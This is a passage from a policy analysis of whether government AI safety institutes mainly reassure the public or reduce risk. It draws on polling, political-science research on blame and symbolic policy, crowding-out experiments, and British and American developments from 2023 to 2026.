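Lundgren and Tallberg told respondents that a regulation was meant to protect people from AI, but not how well it would work, so respondents could have chosen it for either protection or comfort. Those who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety, but this doesn't separate the two motives, since frightened people have more reason to want both.

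Even the less popular options, such as rules written by technology firms, received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. People seem to approve of almost anything described as regulating AI, which slightly supports the view that public AI safety institutions mainly reassure.

### Required or voluntary

Polls about binding rules are a better test, because people who don't follow the details can mistake a voluntary scheme for a compulsory one. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters, in which 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review. Respondents also preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones, by 62% to 24%.

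The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group that favours regulating advanced AI, and it recruited its respondents from online panels that anyone can join. Support for federal oversight also varied with the wording, from 59% to 78% across the institute's eight versions of the question. The highest figure came from a version whose alternative was no regulation, with users solely responsible for illegal activity. But even the least favourable wording produced a clear majority, and the 43-point gap between required and voluntary review is too wide to be explained by the choice of panel.

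If voters cared only about appearances, voluntary review should have polled almost as well as required review, since both show government involvement. The poll therefore counts against the strongest version of the cynic's claim. However, respondents knew from the question which kind of review they were choosing. Someone who reads in a newspaper that the government has tested a new model may never learn that the developer could have refused.

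Voters distinguish much less between measures when a question describes only one. Among Republicans, 72% supported mandatory safety testing before release, and 66% supported authorising the federal AI testing office. From these figures, a politician could reasonably conclude that an office is nearly as popular as a binding rule. Among all voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, although the question did not specify how one would work.

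Pollsters with no stake in the answer have found a similar demand for action. For *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,330 American adults in February and March. It found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. Majorities in both parties said too little had been done, at 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. When people compared Donald Trump with Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, AI regulation divided the parties less than any other issue in the survey. Even so, 73% of Democrats and only 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have handled it better.

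British polling is similar. In one set of results, 89% of people wanted an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers, and only 15% thought AI was already regulated enough. Some 84% worried that the government cared more about the technology industry than about keeping the public safe.

### Answers that cost nothing

People can tell a pollster they want strict rules without giving anything up. They may still vote on the economy or immigration, in which case a politician who ignores their view on AI loses nothing. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters expect AI to become a more important political issue, but they may be predicting how other people will vote as much as saying how they will vote themselves.

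The harms people will act on may also differ from the ones that safety institutes study. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a group that studies campaigning, published an experiment in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI. Over a quarter then signed a real petition for AI regulation. On an index of how strongly each harm moved people to act, environmental damage scored 100 and human extinction scored 14. Preventing catastrophes may therefore be the part of AI policy that wins ministers the fewest votes.

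These surveys didn't include a choice between a measure that works and one that merely looks good, and voters seldom get that choice either. They see what a government announces and spends, and they notice disasters. To find out what voters reward, researchers have to compare how people vote after different government actions.

### Relief and preparedness

Natural disasters make this comparison possible because governments spend money both before and after them, and the amounts vary from place to place. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending in almost every American county with the county's results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself across elections and adjusted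 for national swings.

When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, regardless of the project's size or whether it began and ended within one presidential term.

Yet preparedness was very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that raising it by 1% over two election cycles cut disaster damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so:

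damage prevented per $1 = (0.00105 × $47 billion) ÷ (0.01 × $670 million) ≈ $7.37

Flood defences last longer than four years. After allowing for wear and for the interest the money could have earned, Healy and Malhotra put the total benefit at about $15 for every dollar spent. This is an average, so the next project might be worth less if governments had already paid for the most urgent ones. Still, from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

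An AI safety institute is a form of preparedness, so these results give little hope that voters will reward one for working well. But they are not good evidence that voters reward comforting gestures, because only relief paid directly to individuals won votes. Relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris, won none, though it was presumably visible. AI safety institutes don't pay individuals, so effective and ineffective ones share the same political weakness.

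Prevention may earn votes if people notice it. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency, FEMA, gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million through Project Impact, which involved local businesses and community leaders. The change in the Democratic vote from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. They also point to airport security, which is easy to see and received a lot of money after September 2001, perhaps too much.

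A disaster can make people value prevention, but not for long. The year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Californians voted by 64% to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control, even though most of them lived nowhere near the weak levees. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 ranked repairing the flood defences among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there ranked flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, which may explain some of the fall but surely not all of it.

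### A model of visible security

*Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) uses a formal model to explain why a government that answers to voters may overspend on security they can see. In the model, the government divides its effort between visible measures that each protect against one kind of attack, such as airport screening, and general measures that voters can't observe, such as intelligence work. A terrorist organisation can switch to a different kind of attack when one becomes harder. Voters decide whether to keep the government, whose priorities differ slightly from their own.

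A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this leads to overspending. The government has $10 million, which it can spend on guards, on intelligence or on projects of its own that voters don't care about. It values those projects at their cost and another term in office at $20 million. The terrorists will attack either an airport or a railway station, whichever is easier, and an attack on an undefended target has a 50% chance of success. Each $1 million spent on guards lowers that chance by 4 percentage points at one site, while each $1 million spent on intelligence lowers it by 4 points at both.

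| How the government spends $10 million | Chance at the airport | Chance at the station | Chance where terrorists attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence** | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Guards, split between the sites** | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| **Guards, all at the airport** | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| **The government's own projects** | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The voters would like all the money to go to intelligence. But they can't see intelligence work, so a government could promise it and then spend the money on its own projects. Since voters can count guards, their best rule is to re-elect the government only if it spends the whole $10 million on guards at both sites. The government agrees, because another term is worth more to it than its projects. The chance of a successful attack falls to 30%, which is better than 50% but three times what it would be if voters could see everything.

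Voters could instead vote out any government that suffers a successful attack. Each $1 million spent on intelligence would then raise the government's chance of re-election by 4 percentage points. The government values that increase at only $800,000, so it would still prefer to spend the money on its own projects.

The voters in this example reward what they can check because they have no better evidence, not because they are foolish or panicky. The overspending would disappear if the government shared their priorities, since voters could then trust it to spend the money on intelligence.

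An AI institute also has visible and hidden parts. Anyone can see that it exists, how many people it employs and how many models it has tested, but few can tell whether the tests are good or whether developers acted on the results. A minister who wants credit would gain more by opening an institute, or doubling the number of models it tests, than by spending the same money on improving a test that nobody outside the institute will read about. Attackers who switch from a well-guarded AI model to one they can download are like the terrorists who moved from the airport to the station.

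But the comparison does not explain measures that are purely for show. The guards in the example do protect people, and voters would give no credit for guarding only the airport, because they know the terrorists would go to the station instead. A politician would adopt an empty measure only if voters couldn't tell it was empty, or if the politician wanted something from it other than votes for good security.

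### Avoiding blame

Politicians may want protection from criticism more than they want credit. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that they care mainly about avoiding blame for unpopular actions, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. They therefore try to keep awkward subjects off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass decisions to others or join whichever side proves popular.

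A new institute can help a minister politically even if it doesn't lower any risk. The minister can point to it when accused of having done nothing, refer hard questions to its staff, and put off a decision on binding rules until its experts have reported.

In *The Blame Game*, Hood describes how the wish to avoid blame affects how governments present themselves and organise public bodies. A minister can hand a risky task to a separate agency, and the agency can protect itself by following a written procedure. An AI testing body worried about blame might prefer a standard test it can defend afterwards to an unusual one that is more likely to find a problem. Hood also sees some good in blame, since it can help establish who is responsible for what. An institute with a clear duty to warn the government would be easier to blame for staying silent, so it would have more reason to speak up.

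Delegation may protect ministers less than they hope. When school exam systems failed in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002, the press fiercely criticised ministers, and having separate bodies in charge of the exams probably did little to shield them.

How far the wish to avoid blame drives safety regulators is also uncertain. Hood and Rothstein (2001), in *Risk regulation under pressure*, examined how six British systems for regulating risk responded to demands for more openness. Only three had come under much pressure. Their responses varied, and efforts to prevent blame explained only part of the pattern. *On credit and blame* warns that researchers often use claiming credit and avoiding blame to explain policy without understanding these motives well. Almost any decision can look like blame avoidance in hindsight, which makes the theory hard to disprove.

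There is more direct evidence that politicians assign responsibility unevenly. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* reports research by Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen, who gave elected officials data on the performance of public organisations. The data made officials more willing to hold managers responsible only when the results were poor. Moynihan and Nielsen concluded that managers who understand this will try to avoid bad scores rather than achieve excellent ones. The head of an AI institute who understood this would prefer to publish a number that can only go up, such as the total of models tested, and would have little reason to publish an estimate of how many hazards the tests miss.

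### Placebo policies

Allan McConnell, a political scientist at the University of Sydney, compares some policies to placebos, which can make patients feel better without treating the disease. He uses the term for policies that governments adopt at least partly to show that they are responding to a hard problem, rather than to deal with its causes. The idea is close to symbolic policy, but McConnell focuses on why a government would choose such a measure.

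The explanation starts with a "policy trap", in which governments face pressure to address a problem "but have limited capacity to do so", according to the definition quoted in Bandau's *Self-Inflicted Policy Traps and the Politics of Squaring the Circle*. Doing nothing invites criticism, and a serious attempt might fail, cost a great deal or anger powerful groups, so a placebo is often the least risky option. McConnell's main example is the "Drugs Tsar" whom Tony Blair's government appointed in 1998 to coordinate British policy on illegal drugs, a problem no government had come close to solving.

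A politician in a policy trap may sincerely hope that a new post or office will help, and choose it because everything else looks worse. Tenbensel points out in *Placebo policies won't fix crises* that knowing one must do something is different from knowing what to do.

AI is a good example of a policy trap. The public wants action, the science of testing is immature, and the companies that build frontier models may be in another country. But a government's limited capacity to regulate is also a good reason to set up a research institute, because the institute can teach it how. An AI institute that hires specialists and develops better tests makes the government more capable, whereas appointing a drugs tsar with no new powers or knowledge changes little. It would be fairer to call the institute a placebo if the government then showed no interest in using what the institute had learned.

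### Fear of a disaster

Politicians also have a reason to want real protection, because a catastrophe could end their careers. ’t Hart and McConnell note that after a disaster, people often ask why the government did nothing to prevent it. A minister who had opened an ineffective institute could point to it, but would struggle to defend it under questioning.

Voters sometimes punish leaders for disasters, even ones nobody could have prevented. *Random Events, Economic Losses, and Retrospective Voting* (Healy and Malhotra 2010) found that the president's party lost votes where tornadoes had caused economic damage. Their 2009 study, which covered many more kinds of disaster, found no clear penalty for damage. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but that how officials responded mattered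 far more.

This gives a leader a stronger incentive to respond well to a disaster than to prevent it, since a good response can win back much of the lost support. That may not hold for a very large catastrophe. After Katrina, the federal government sent more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast, but the president's party still lost heavily in the next two national elections. News coverage had focused on the botched rescue rather than the later relief money, though voters had many other reasons to turn against the party.

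The incentive weakens further when catastrophes are rare. In the numerical example, if terrorists attack in every term, a government that voters would throw out after a successful attack will pay for intelligence only if it values another term at more than $25 million. If they attack in only one term out of ten, each $1 million of intelligence raises the chance of re-election by 0.4 percentage points, so the government must value another term at more than $250 million. A leader who expects to leave office before any AI catastrophe happens has little to fear from voters, though conscience or concern for reputation might still motivate them to reduce the risk.

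Politicians may not weigh probabilities so calmly. Boing Boing's *Probability neglect* (2011) describes a paper, *A Policy Maker's Dilemma*, which argues that officials choose counterterrorism policies partly according to the blame they expect if they fail to stop an attack. In its experiments, people's spending priorities and judgments of blame depended on how severe and upsetting an attack was, and hardly at all on how likely it was. A horrifying but improbable AI disaster could therefore get more attention than its probability alone would justify. That would help correct the neglect of rare events, but it would favour dangers that are easy to picture and could still lead to a showy measure instead of a useful one.

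### Getting caught

A politician who relies on an empty measure also risks being exposed. In the numerical example, suppose journalists or outside experts might discover that the government had spent the $10 million on its own projects instead of intelligence, and that voters would then vote it out. The government would save $10 million by cheating but risk losing a term worth $20 million, so it would spend the money on intelligence if the chance of discovery were above 50%. Voters would then no longer have to insist on guards, and the chance of a successful attack would fall to 10%.

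The New York State Comptroller's staff exposed New York City's weak enforcement of its AI hiring law without needing secret information. Checking an institute that tests frontier models is much harder when its results are private and most people who can judge them work for AI companies or the institute itself.

Opposition politicians have the strongest motive to look for failures, but they are not very careful critics. LSE USAPP (2014), a blog on American politics, describes how Republicans blamed President Obama and the federal disease agency for not doing enough during that year's Ebola scare, while Democrats blamed Republicans for cutting the agency's budget. Both sides mainly wanted to make their opponents look bad. An essay from the think tank Brookings (2013) describes a "blame trap" in which such attacks lead to stalemate, and the stalemate makes voters more cynical and the next attack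 more believable.

If rivals attack a good institute as fiercely as an empty one, their criticism gives ministers no reason to build a good one. The threat of exposure improves an institute only when voters can tell whether an attack is justified, and for that they need evidence from someone other than the ministers or their rivals.

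## How an institution lowers or raises pressure for stronger rules

If voters can't tell an effective AI institute from an ineffective one, the ineffective one may satisfy them just as well, and they may stop asking for stronger rules. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in the 1960s that much regulation of American business had this effect.

### Edelman on quiet publics

Edelman made the argument in an article, *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), and developed it in a book, *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). Congress had passed laws to protect ordinary people from monopolies, unfair railway charges and similar abuses. Scholars who studied the agencies enforcing these laws often found that the public had received little of what Congress had promised, while some regulated industries had done well. Edelman wanted to know why the public so rarely complained.

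Edelman's answer was that organised groups and the general public want different things. A railway company wants a particular rate, notices if it doesn't get it, and asks again. Most people want something less specific: they feel threatened by something large and hard to understand, and want to know that someone has it under control. A new law or agency can reassure them. They then go quiet, while the organised groups keep bargaining over details that few other people follow. Edelman also thought that the most widely publicised parts of a regulatory law tended to have the least effect on who gained and who lost.

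For AI, this would mean that public interest fades once a safety institute opens, while developers keep lobbying over the wording of any rule that might bind them. But Edelman relied on histories of agencies and on psychological research, and did not measure opinion before and after a law passed. People might have gone quiet because something else had caught their attention. The Annenberg poll also suggests that most Americans aren't satisfied with what their government has done about AI, though answering a pollster takes far less effort than campaigning.

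### The arithmetic of the net effect

An institution can reduce harm directly and also change the chance that a stronger law passes. If the two effects simply add up:

net effect = d + (p₁ − p₀) × s

Here d is the harm the institution prevents through its own work, s is the harm the stronger law would prevent, p₀ is the chance that law passes without the institution, and p₁ is the chance it passes with the institution.

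Suppose an institute in a large country prevents 5 expected deaths a year, and a stronger law would prevent 40. Without the institute, the law has a 30% chance of passing.

| Chance of the law with the institute | Direct effect | Political effect | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **15%** | +5 | −6 | −1 |
| **17.5%** | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| **30%** | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| **40%** | +5 | +4 | +9 |

The institute has no net effect on deaths if it lowers the chance of the law passing by d ÷ s, or 12.5 percentage points. That threshold rises if the institute's own work prevents more deaths, and falls if the law would have prevented more. If the law would have prevented 200 deaths, a fall of 2.5 points would cancel out the benefit of the institute's testing.

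The two effects may not simply add up. If the law would catch every flaw that the institute catches, the institute adds nothing once the law has passed, and the break-even fall shrinks from 12.5 points to 10. An institute could also delay a law without preventing it. In the example, a one-year delay means 40 more deaths, which the institute would need eight years to offset. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017) formally models the contest between activists, companies and regulators as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for another to give way. In the model, companies' ability to regulate themselves saves the government administrative costs but also causes delay.

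Nobody knows p₀ or p₁ for any real AI institution. Researchers have instead tested, mostly in environmental policy, whether people support a strong measure less after hearing about a weak one.

### Experiments that found crowding out

Companies sometimes promise to regulate themselves, hoping to avoid a law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether this works on three groups that often demand environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. Their samples included 1,708 American adults, 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society (a bird conservation group), 1,722 people who had signed a petition on climate change, and about 1,500 officials, most in local government.

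Participants first said whether the government should impose a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic containers for packaged food and drink. They then imagined that companies had taken voluntary steps, and answered again. The researchers varied how many companies took part and how much they did. In the plastics case, all or half of the manufacturers would make containers with at least 70% recycled content (a "deep" programme) or 30% (a "shallow" one). Other cases concerned tuna fishing, fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, insecticides that may kill bees, and wind turbines that kill birds.

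The researchers measured support for the strict rule on a scale from 0 to 100. The drops in support below are for the first case each activist considered and come from *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018).

| Voluntary programme | Fall in support, Audubon affiliates | Fall in support, petition signers |
|---|---|---|
| **All companies, deep** | 20 points | 19 points |
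| **All companies, shallow** | 16 points | 13 points |
| **Half of companies, deep** | 3 points | 1 point |
| **Half of companies, shallow** | 3 points | 0 points |

The number of companies that joined mattered much more than what they agreed to do. Modest programmes also reduced demand for strict rules among officials and the general public, again mostly when the whole industry took part. This is worse than Edelman's theory would suggest, because people who donate to a conservation group or sign petitions lost interest along with the unorganised public.

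Some of the fall is reasonable, because a ban on plastic would achieve less if every container already had 70% recycled content. The small difference between deep and shallow programmes is harder to defend, but participants may not have known which was which. Each person saw only one level of ambition for any one issue, and few people know whether 30% recycled content is a lot, whereas anyone can understand "all companies". Most American packaging at the time had well under 10%. An AI institute that announces agreements with every leading developer could benefit from the same effect, even if the agreements require little.

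Malhotra (2019) also describes simulations of the political contest. Supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases if companies did nothing, in 16% if the whole industry adopted a shallow programme, and in 4% if it adopted a deep one. If an AI institute reduced the chance of a law in the same proportion as the shallow programme did, the chance in the invented country would fall from 30% to about 7%. The net effect would be 5 − 0.23 × 40 = −4.2, so the institute would lead to about four more deaths a year.

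An AI institute is a public measure, though, so experiments on a weak government policy may be a closer match than experiments on companies' promises. In six American experiments published in 2019, researchers tested whether a "nudge", a policy that steers people without compelling them, would reduce support for a carbon tax. The nudge would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. Participants imagined that they were policymakers. Among 201 participants, 70% of those who could only accept or reject the tax accepted it, compared with 55% of those who could also choose the nudge, even though the second group could choose both.

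A repeat with about 400 people found a smaller drop, from 72% to 63%, which could have been due to chance. In a later experiment, where the description of the tax stressed its costs, support fell from 45% to 26% when the renewable electricity nudge was available. A nudge about pensions made no difference to support for the carbon tax, so participants weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The effect also appeared among graduates of a public policy school, many of whom had worked on policy. Of those asked about the tax first, 76% supported it, compared with 59% of those asked about the nudge first.

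In the last experiment, support for the tax was 60% among people who considered the nudge first, and 72% if they also learned that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions. Support for the nudge itself barely changed, from 82% to 79%. An AI institute that is frank about what it can't do might therefore keep its own support without weakening the case for a law.

People may also press less for stronger rules if they think they have done enough themselves. Seth Werfel's *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017) tested this in Japan, where the government had urged people to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people and asked half of them to tick off the ways they saved energy. Those who received the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher carbon tax, according to Kubota's *Emphasizing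 individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (2017).

Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it before. Those who ticked the most boxes turned most strongly against government action. A list with only one very easy action had no effect, which fits the idea that people must feel they have made real progress. Werfel also tested whether people opposed the tax because they felt morally good about themselves, but the result was inconclusive. In a New Zealand survey experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties, described in Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, a message about saving energy and reducing waste at home also lowered support for climate policy in farming.

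### Experiments that found little or no crowding out

Other researchers have looked for the same effect and mostly failed to find it. The most direct challenge comes from *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* ESG, short for environmental, social and governance, is a label for companies' efforts on social problems. Kim, Macey and Underhill ran two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans, using material from real companies instead of imaginary promises.

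In one experiment, reading about Coca-Cola's pledges to reduce plastic waste had no significant effect on participants' support for laws that make customers pay a refundable deposit on bottles. Coca-Cola has supported such laws in some places and opposed them in others, so the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that the company supported them and others that it opposed them. The pledges made people think better of Coca-Cola but didn't make its position on the laws more persuasive.

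For the other experiment, Kim and colleagues chose a topic on which opinions should be easy to change. They used neonics, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views about them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found the most crowding out on that issue. They showed participants material on Walmart's efforts to protect bees, together with an endorsement from Friends of the Earth, an environmental group. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100.

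Kim and colleagues also repeated the test in which a whole industry acts voluntarily. They found no significant effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than two points, which was only marginally significant. The original experiments therefore probably exaggerated the effect on the general public, but the repeat did not cover activists or officials, who have more influence over whether a bill passes.

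Dana and Nadler (2019) found in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that when companies announced they would voluntarily adopt a practice, such as sustainable forestry or keeping hens out of cages, support for making it compulsory could rise. The effect depended on people's politics.

*Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) also found no crowding out in Australia and Iran. In the larger experiment, about 625 Australians either rated eight lifestyle changes, rated eight government energy policies or took a science quiz. Those who rated only lifestyle changes then supported government climate policies as much as the others did. But with around 200 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

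*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) describes a Swiss experiment on what happens when someone exposes a voluntary measure as mostly for show. Kolcava divided 2,112 people into three groups. The first read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. The second read that retailers were voluntarily cutting plastic waste, or that car importers were voluntarily cutting emissions. The third read the same claims, followed by a magazine-style article accusing the companies of greenwashing, which means exaggerating how much they do for the environment.

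Compared with the neutral text, the accusation lowered people's ratings of how well the voluntary measures worked by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale. But it had no significant effect on their support for compulsory reporting or strict regulation. Support for regulating disposable products was already high, so it had limited room to rise. Readers of the plastics article also held consumers more responsible for the problem, so some may have decided to shop differently rather than ask for a law.

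Exposing an ineffective AI institute might therefore lower the public's opinion of it without leading people to demand a stronger one. But the companies' claims hadn't significantly reduced support for regulation in the first place, so there was no clear loss for the accusation to reverse.

### Why the results disagree

A weak measure can both lower and raise demand for a strong one. Kim and colleagues found signs of this among people who read about Walmart. These readers were more likely to think that someone was already fixing the problem, which was associated with lower support for regulation. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, which was associated with higher support. The total effect can therefore be close to zero even if both reactions are real, and a small change in the wording could make it positive or negative.

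The effect also depends on people's existing views. In Kolcava's experiment, left-leaning participants wanted somewhat less regulation after reading about companies' voluntary efforts, while right-leaning participants wanted slightly more, though the second change was not significant on its own. Someone who already wants a rule can only be talked out of it, and the reverse is true of someone who doesn't, so an experiment on environmental activists will tend to find more crowding out than one on the whole population. The pattern could be different for AI regulation, because American opinion on it is less divided by party.

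The results probably also depend on how researchers ask the question. In the nudge experiments, people considered the weak and strong policies together and chose which to adopt. Ghasemi and colleagues showed people one kind of policy and later asked about another, which gave them less reason to treat the two as alternatives. Legislators often consider both policies together, as when a minister who opposes an AI licensing bill points to the safety institute in the same debate. Most voters will have heard about the institute months before that debate, if at all.

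Only weak evidence supports another explanation, that the nudge reduces support for the carbon tax by offering a way to avoid paying it. When the researchers stressed how much the tax would raise prices, fewer people supported it, but the nudge did not reduce support by any more than before. Support rose when they explained that the revenue could reduce other taxes, but this may only show that people prefer a cheaper tax.

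Crowding out seems real in some settings but usually small among the general public, and the largest estimates come from people who imagined that an entire industry had already acted. None of these experiments tested a public AI safety institute. They also measured opinions shortly after people had read a few paragraphs, not the chance that a law passes, which is the quantity used in the formula. A five-point fall in public support might make no difference if two-thirds of voters want the law anyway, but it could decide a close vote in a legislature.

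### The data centre question

A poll on AI suggests a much larger effect than most of these experiments did. In the June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute, 57% of likely American voters supported banning a local data centre if the alternative was building it with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was a data centre with required safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred to build it. The safeguards covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and worker protection.

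The same thing happened with the survey's questions about AI models. When respondents could choose only between a temporary ban and no rules, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no rules. When they could choose between mandatory safety standards and an outright ban on systems more powerful than today's, only 21% chose the ban. This comparison is less exact because the two bans differ.

Many people who stop supporting a ban when the second question offers safeguards may have wanted the ban only because the other option was worse. Suppose a resident expects a data centre to bring the town $10 million in benefits, but to cause $30 million of harm without rules or $5 million with safeguards. She prefers a ban to building it without rules, which would leave the town $20 million worse off. But she prefers building it with safeguards to a ban, because the town would end up $5 million better off. She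 changes her answer because safeguards would prevent most of the harm and keep the benefits, not because she has become complacent.

If the safeguards actually reduced the harm only to $25 million, building the data centre would leave the town $15 million worse off. She should then have kept supporting the ban, and her change of mind would reflect false comfort. The poll can't distinguish the two cases because respondents were told that the safeguards would exist, but not how well they would work.

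Crowding out support for stronger rules is not always a loss. The net-effect formula counts only the harm a law averts, but a ban that averts a lot of harm may also eliminate a lot of benefit. A safeguard that provides most of the protection and keeps most of the benefit ought to reduce support for a ban.

The result also may not fully apply to institutes that test models with developers' permission, because the safeguards in the poll were compulsory. In another question, a large majority preferred required review of AI models to voluntary review. A poll would have to offer voluntary testing as the alternative to a ban to show whether an institute like AISI reduces support for one. Two-thirds of the people who supported the data centre ban also seem to have still supported it when offered safeguards, perhaps because they objected to noise or electricity bills, which AI rules would not address.

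### How an institution can make stronger rules likelier

An institution with no power over developers can still increase pressure for stronger rules by publishing a warning. In January 1964, an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The committee could not regulate anyone, but within months the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, announced a rule that would require health warnings on cigarette packets and in advertisements.

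Congress then passed a weaker law. From 1966, packets had to say that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", but the law barred the Commission from requiring any warning in advertisements until mid-1969. So the report led to a binding rule, but that rule delayed a stronger one for several years. Congress's ban on cigarette advertising on radio and television took effect only in 1971.

A warning cannot increase public pressure for stronger rules while it stays private, and AISI and its American counterpart keep much of their work private. An institute that depends on developers for access also has a reason to avoid calling for rules they oppose. It could still publish facts that don't help attackers, such as how many serious flaws remained at launch or how often a developer ignored its advice.

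Successful work may also increase support for stronger rules. Montfort et al. (2023) surveyed Swiss voters just before a 2021 referendum on a climate law. Voters who thought earlier climate policies had worked were more willing to accept higher carbon prices, particularly if they were conservative or did not see climate change as an important issue. This is a correlation, and people who like climate policy may be quicker to believe that it works. But it is the opposite of what we would expect if successful institutions made people complacent.

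The difference may depend on who gets the credit. People who hear that a government policy worked may conclude that the government can handle a larger one, while people who hear that companies solved the problem voluntarily may conclude that a law is unnecessary. When AISI finds a flaw and a developer fixes it before release, the news could support either conclusion. The headline "Government testers caught a dangerous flaw" makes a better case for compulsory testing than "company fixes flaw after voluntary review".

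How an institute describes its role could also help. In *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, Raimi (2021) recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal. Ghasemi and colleagues cite an experiment by Sparkman, Attari and Weber that supports this advice. When people recalled things they had done for the environment, their support for a carbon tax fell at first, but the effect reversed if they thought about how those actions reflected their values. By analogy, an institute could present each voluntary test as preparation for a legal requirement to test. Ministers who want to avoid such a law would probably not want the tests described this way.

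Trained staff make a strong law more practical. A licensing authority needs people who can test a frontier model, and a government without them can reasonably say that it isn't ready to license anything. An institute removes that objection by training those people, and their experience can also make the law work better once it passes. In the invented country, suppose the institute still halves the law's chance of passing, from 30% to 15%, but its experienced staff would allow the law to prevent 50 deaths instead of 40. The law's expected benefit is then 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 deaths averted, compared with 0.30 × 40 = 12 without the institute. The institute also prevents 5 deaths directly, so its net effect is +0.5 instead of −1. The gain from experienced staff disappears if they leave for AI companies before the law passes.

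An institution can also write a standard that legislators later adopt into law. Legislators rarely know how to define an adequate safety test, and if companies already use a definition, it is easier to answer the objection that nobody could comply with it. In 2023 NIST, a federal agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, gave the framework legal force in that state by making it a measure of whether a company's risk management was reasonable.

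If an institute has agreed to a mild test to keep developers cooperative, a law that copies the test will also be mild, and companies that have spent money on complying will resist changing it. The greater danger is a weak national law that stops states from adopting stronger rules, as the cigarette law stopped the Federal Trade Commission. American voters seem to dislike the idea of blocking state laws. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, while half would let them act until Congress passes federal rules and another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

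## What happened in Britain and the United States from 2023 to 2026

Britain and the United States each launched an AI safety institute in November 2023. Three years later, neither country had a national law requiring developers to let the government test a frontier model before release. The institutes may have served as a substitute for such a law, delayed it or helped prepare for it, and there is some evidence for each possibility.

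### Sunak's promise

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced AISI in a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He said he wanted to give the public "the peace of mind that we will keep you safe", and that people did not need to lose sleep yet over the risk of AI wiping out humanity. He was openly offering reassurance before the institute had tested any models. But he also made the practical argument that only the developers were testing their models, and that the country should not let them judge their own work.

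In the same speech, Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. AISI was meant to provide that understanding. In February 2024 his government accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate, once the risks were better understood.

The government had already decided against new AI legislation in a policy paper of March 2023, seven months before Sunak's speech, so AISI did not replace a bill at this stage. It did give ministers a better reason to wait, which was to learn more before legislating. If ministers were sincere, the case for waiting should have weakened as AISI learned more.

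### Labour's bill

The Labour Party won the July 2024 general election after promising binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. AISI's existence had not stopped a major party from promising stronger measures. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year. His bill would have made the companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and given AISI more independence from ministers.

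Under this plan, AISI would lay the groundwork for a law. Supporters of compulsory tests made the same connection in a House of Lords debate that month, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024). One speaker recalled that a Lords committee had called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models, and noted that AISI was making progress on standards. The speaker also wanted proportionate rules that would spare open-source developers and small companies.

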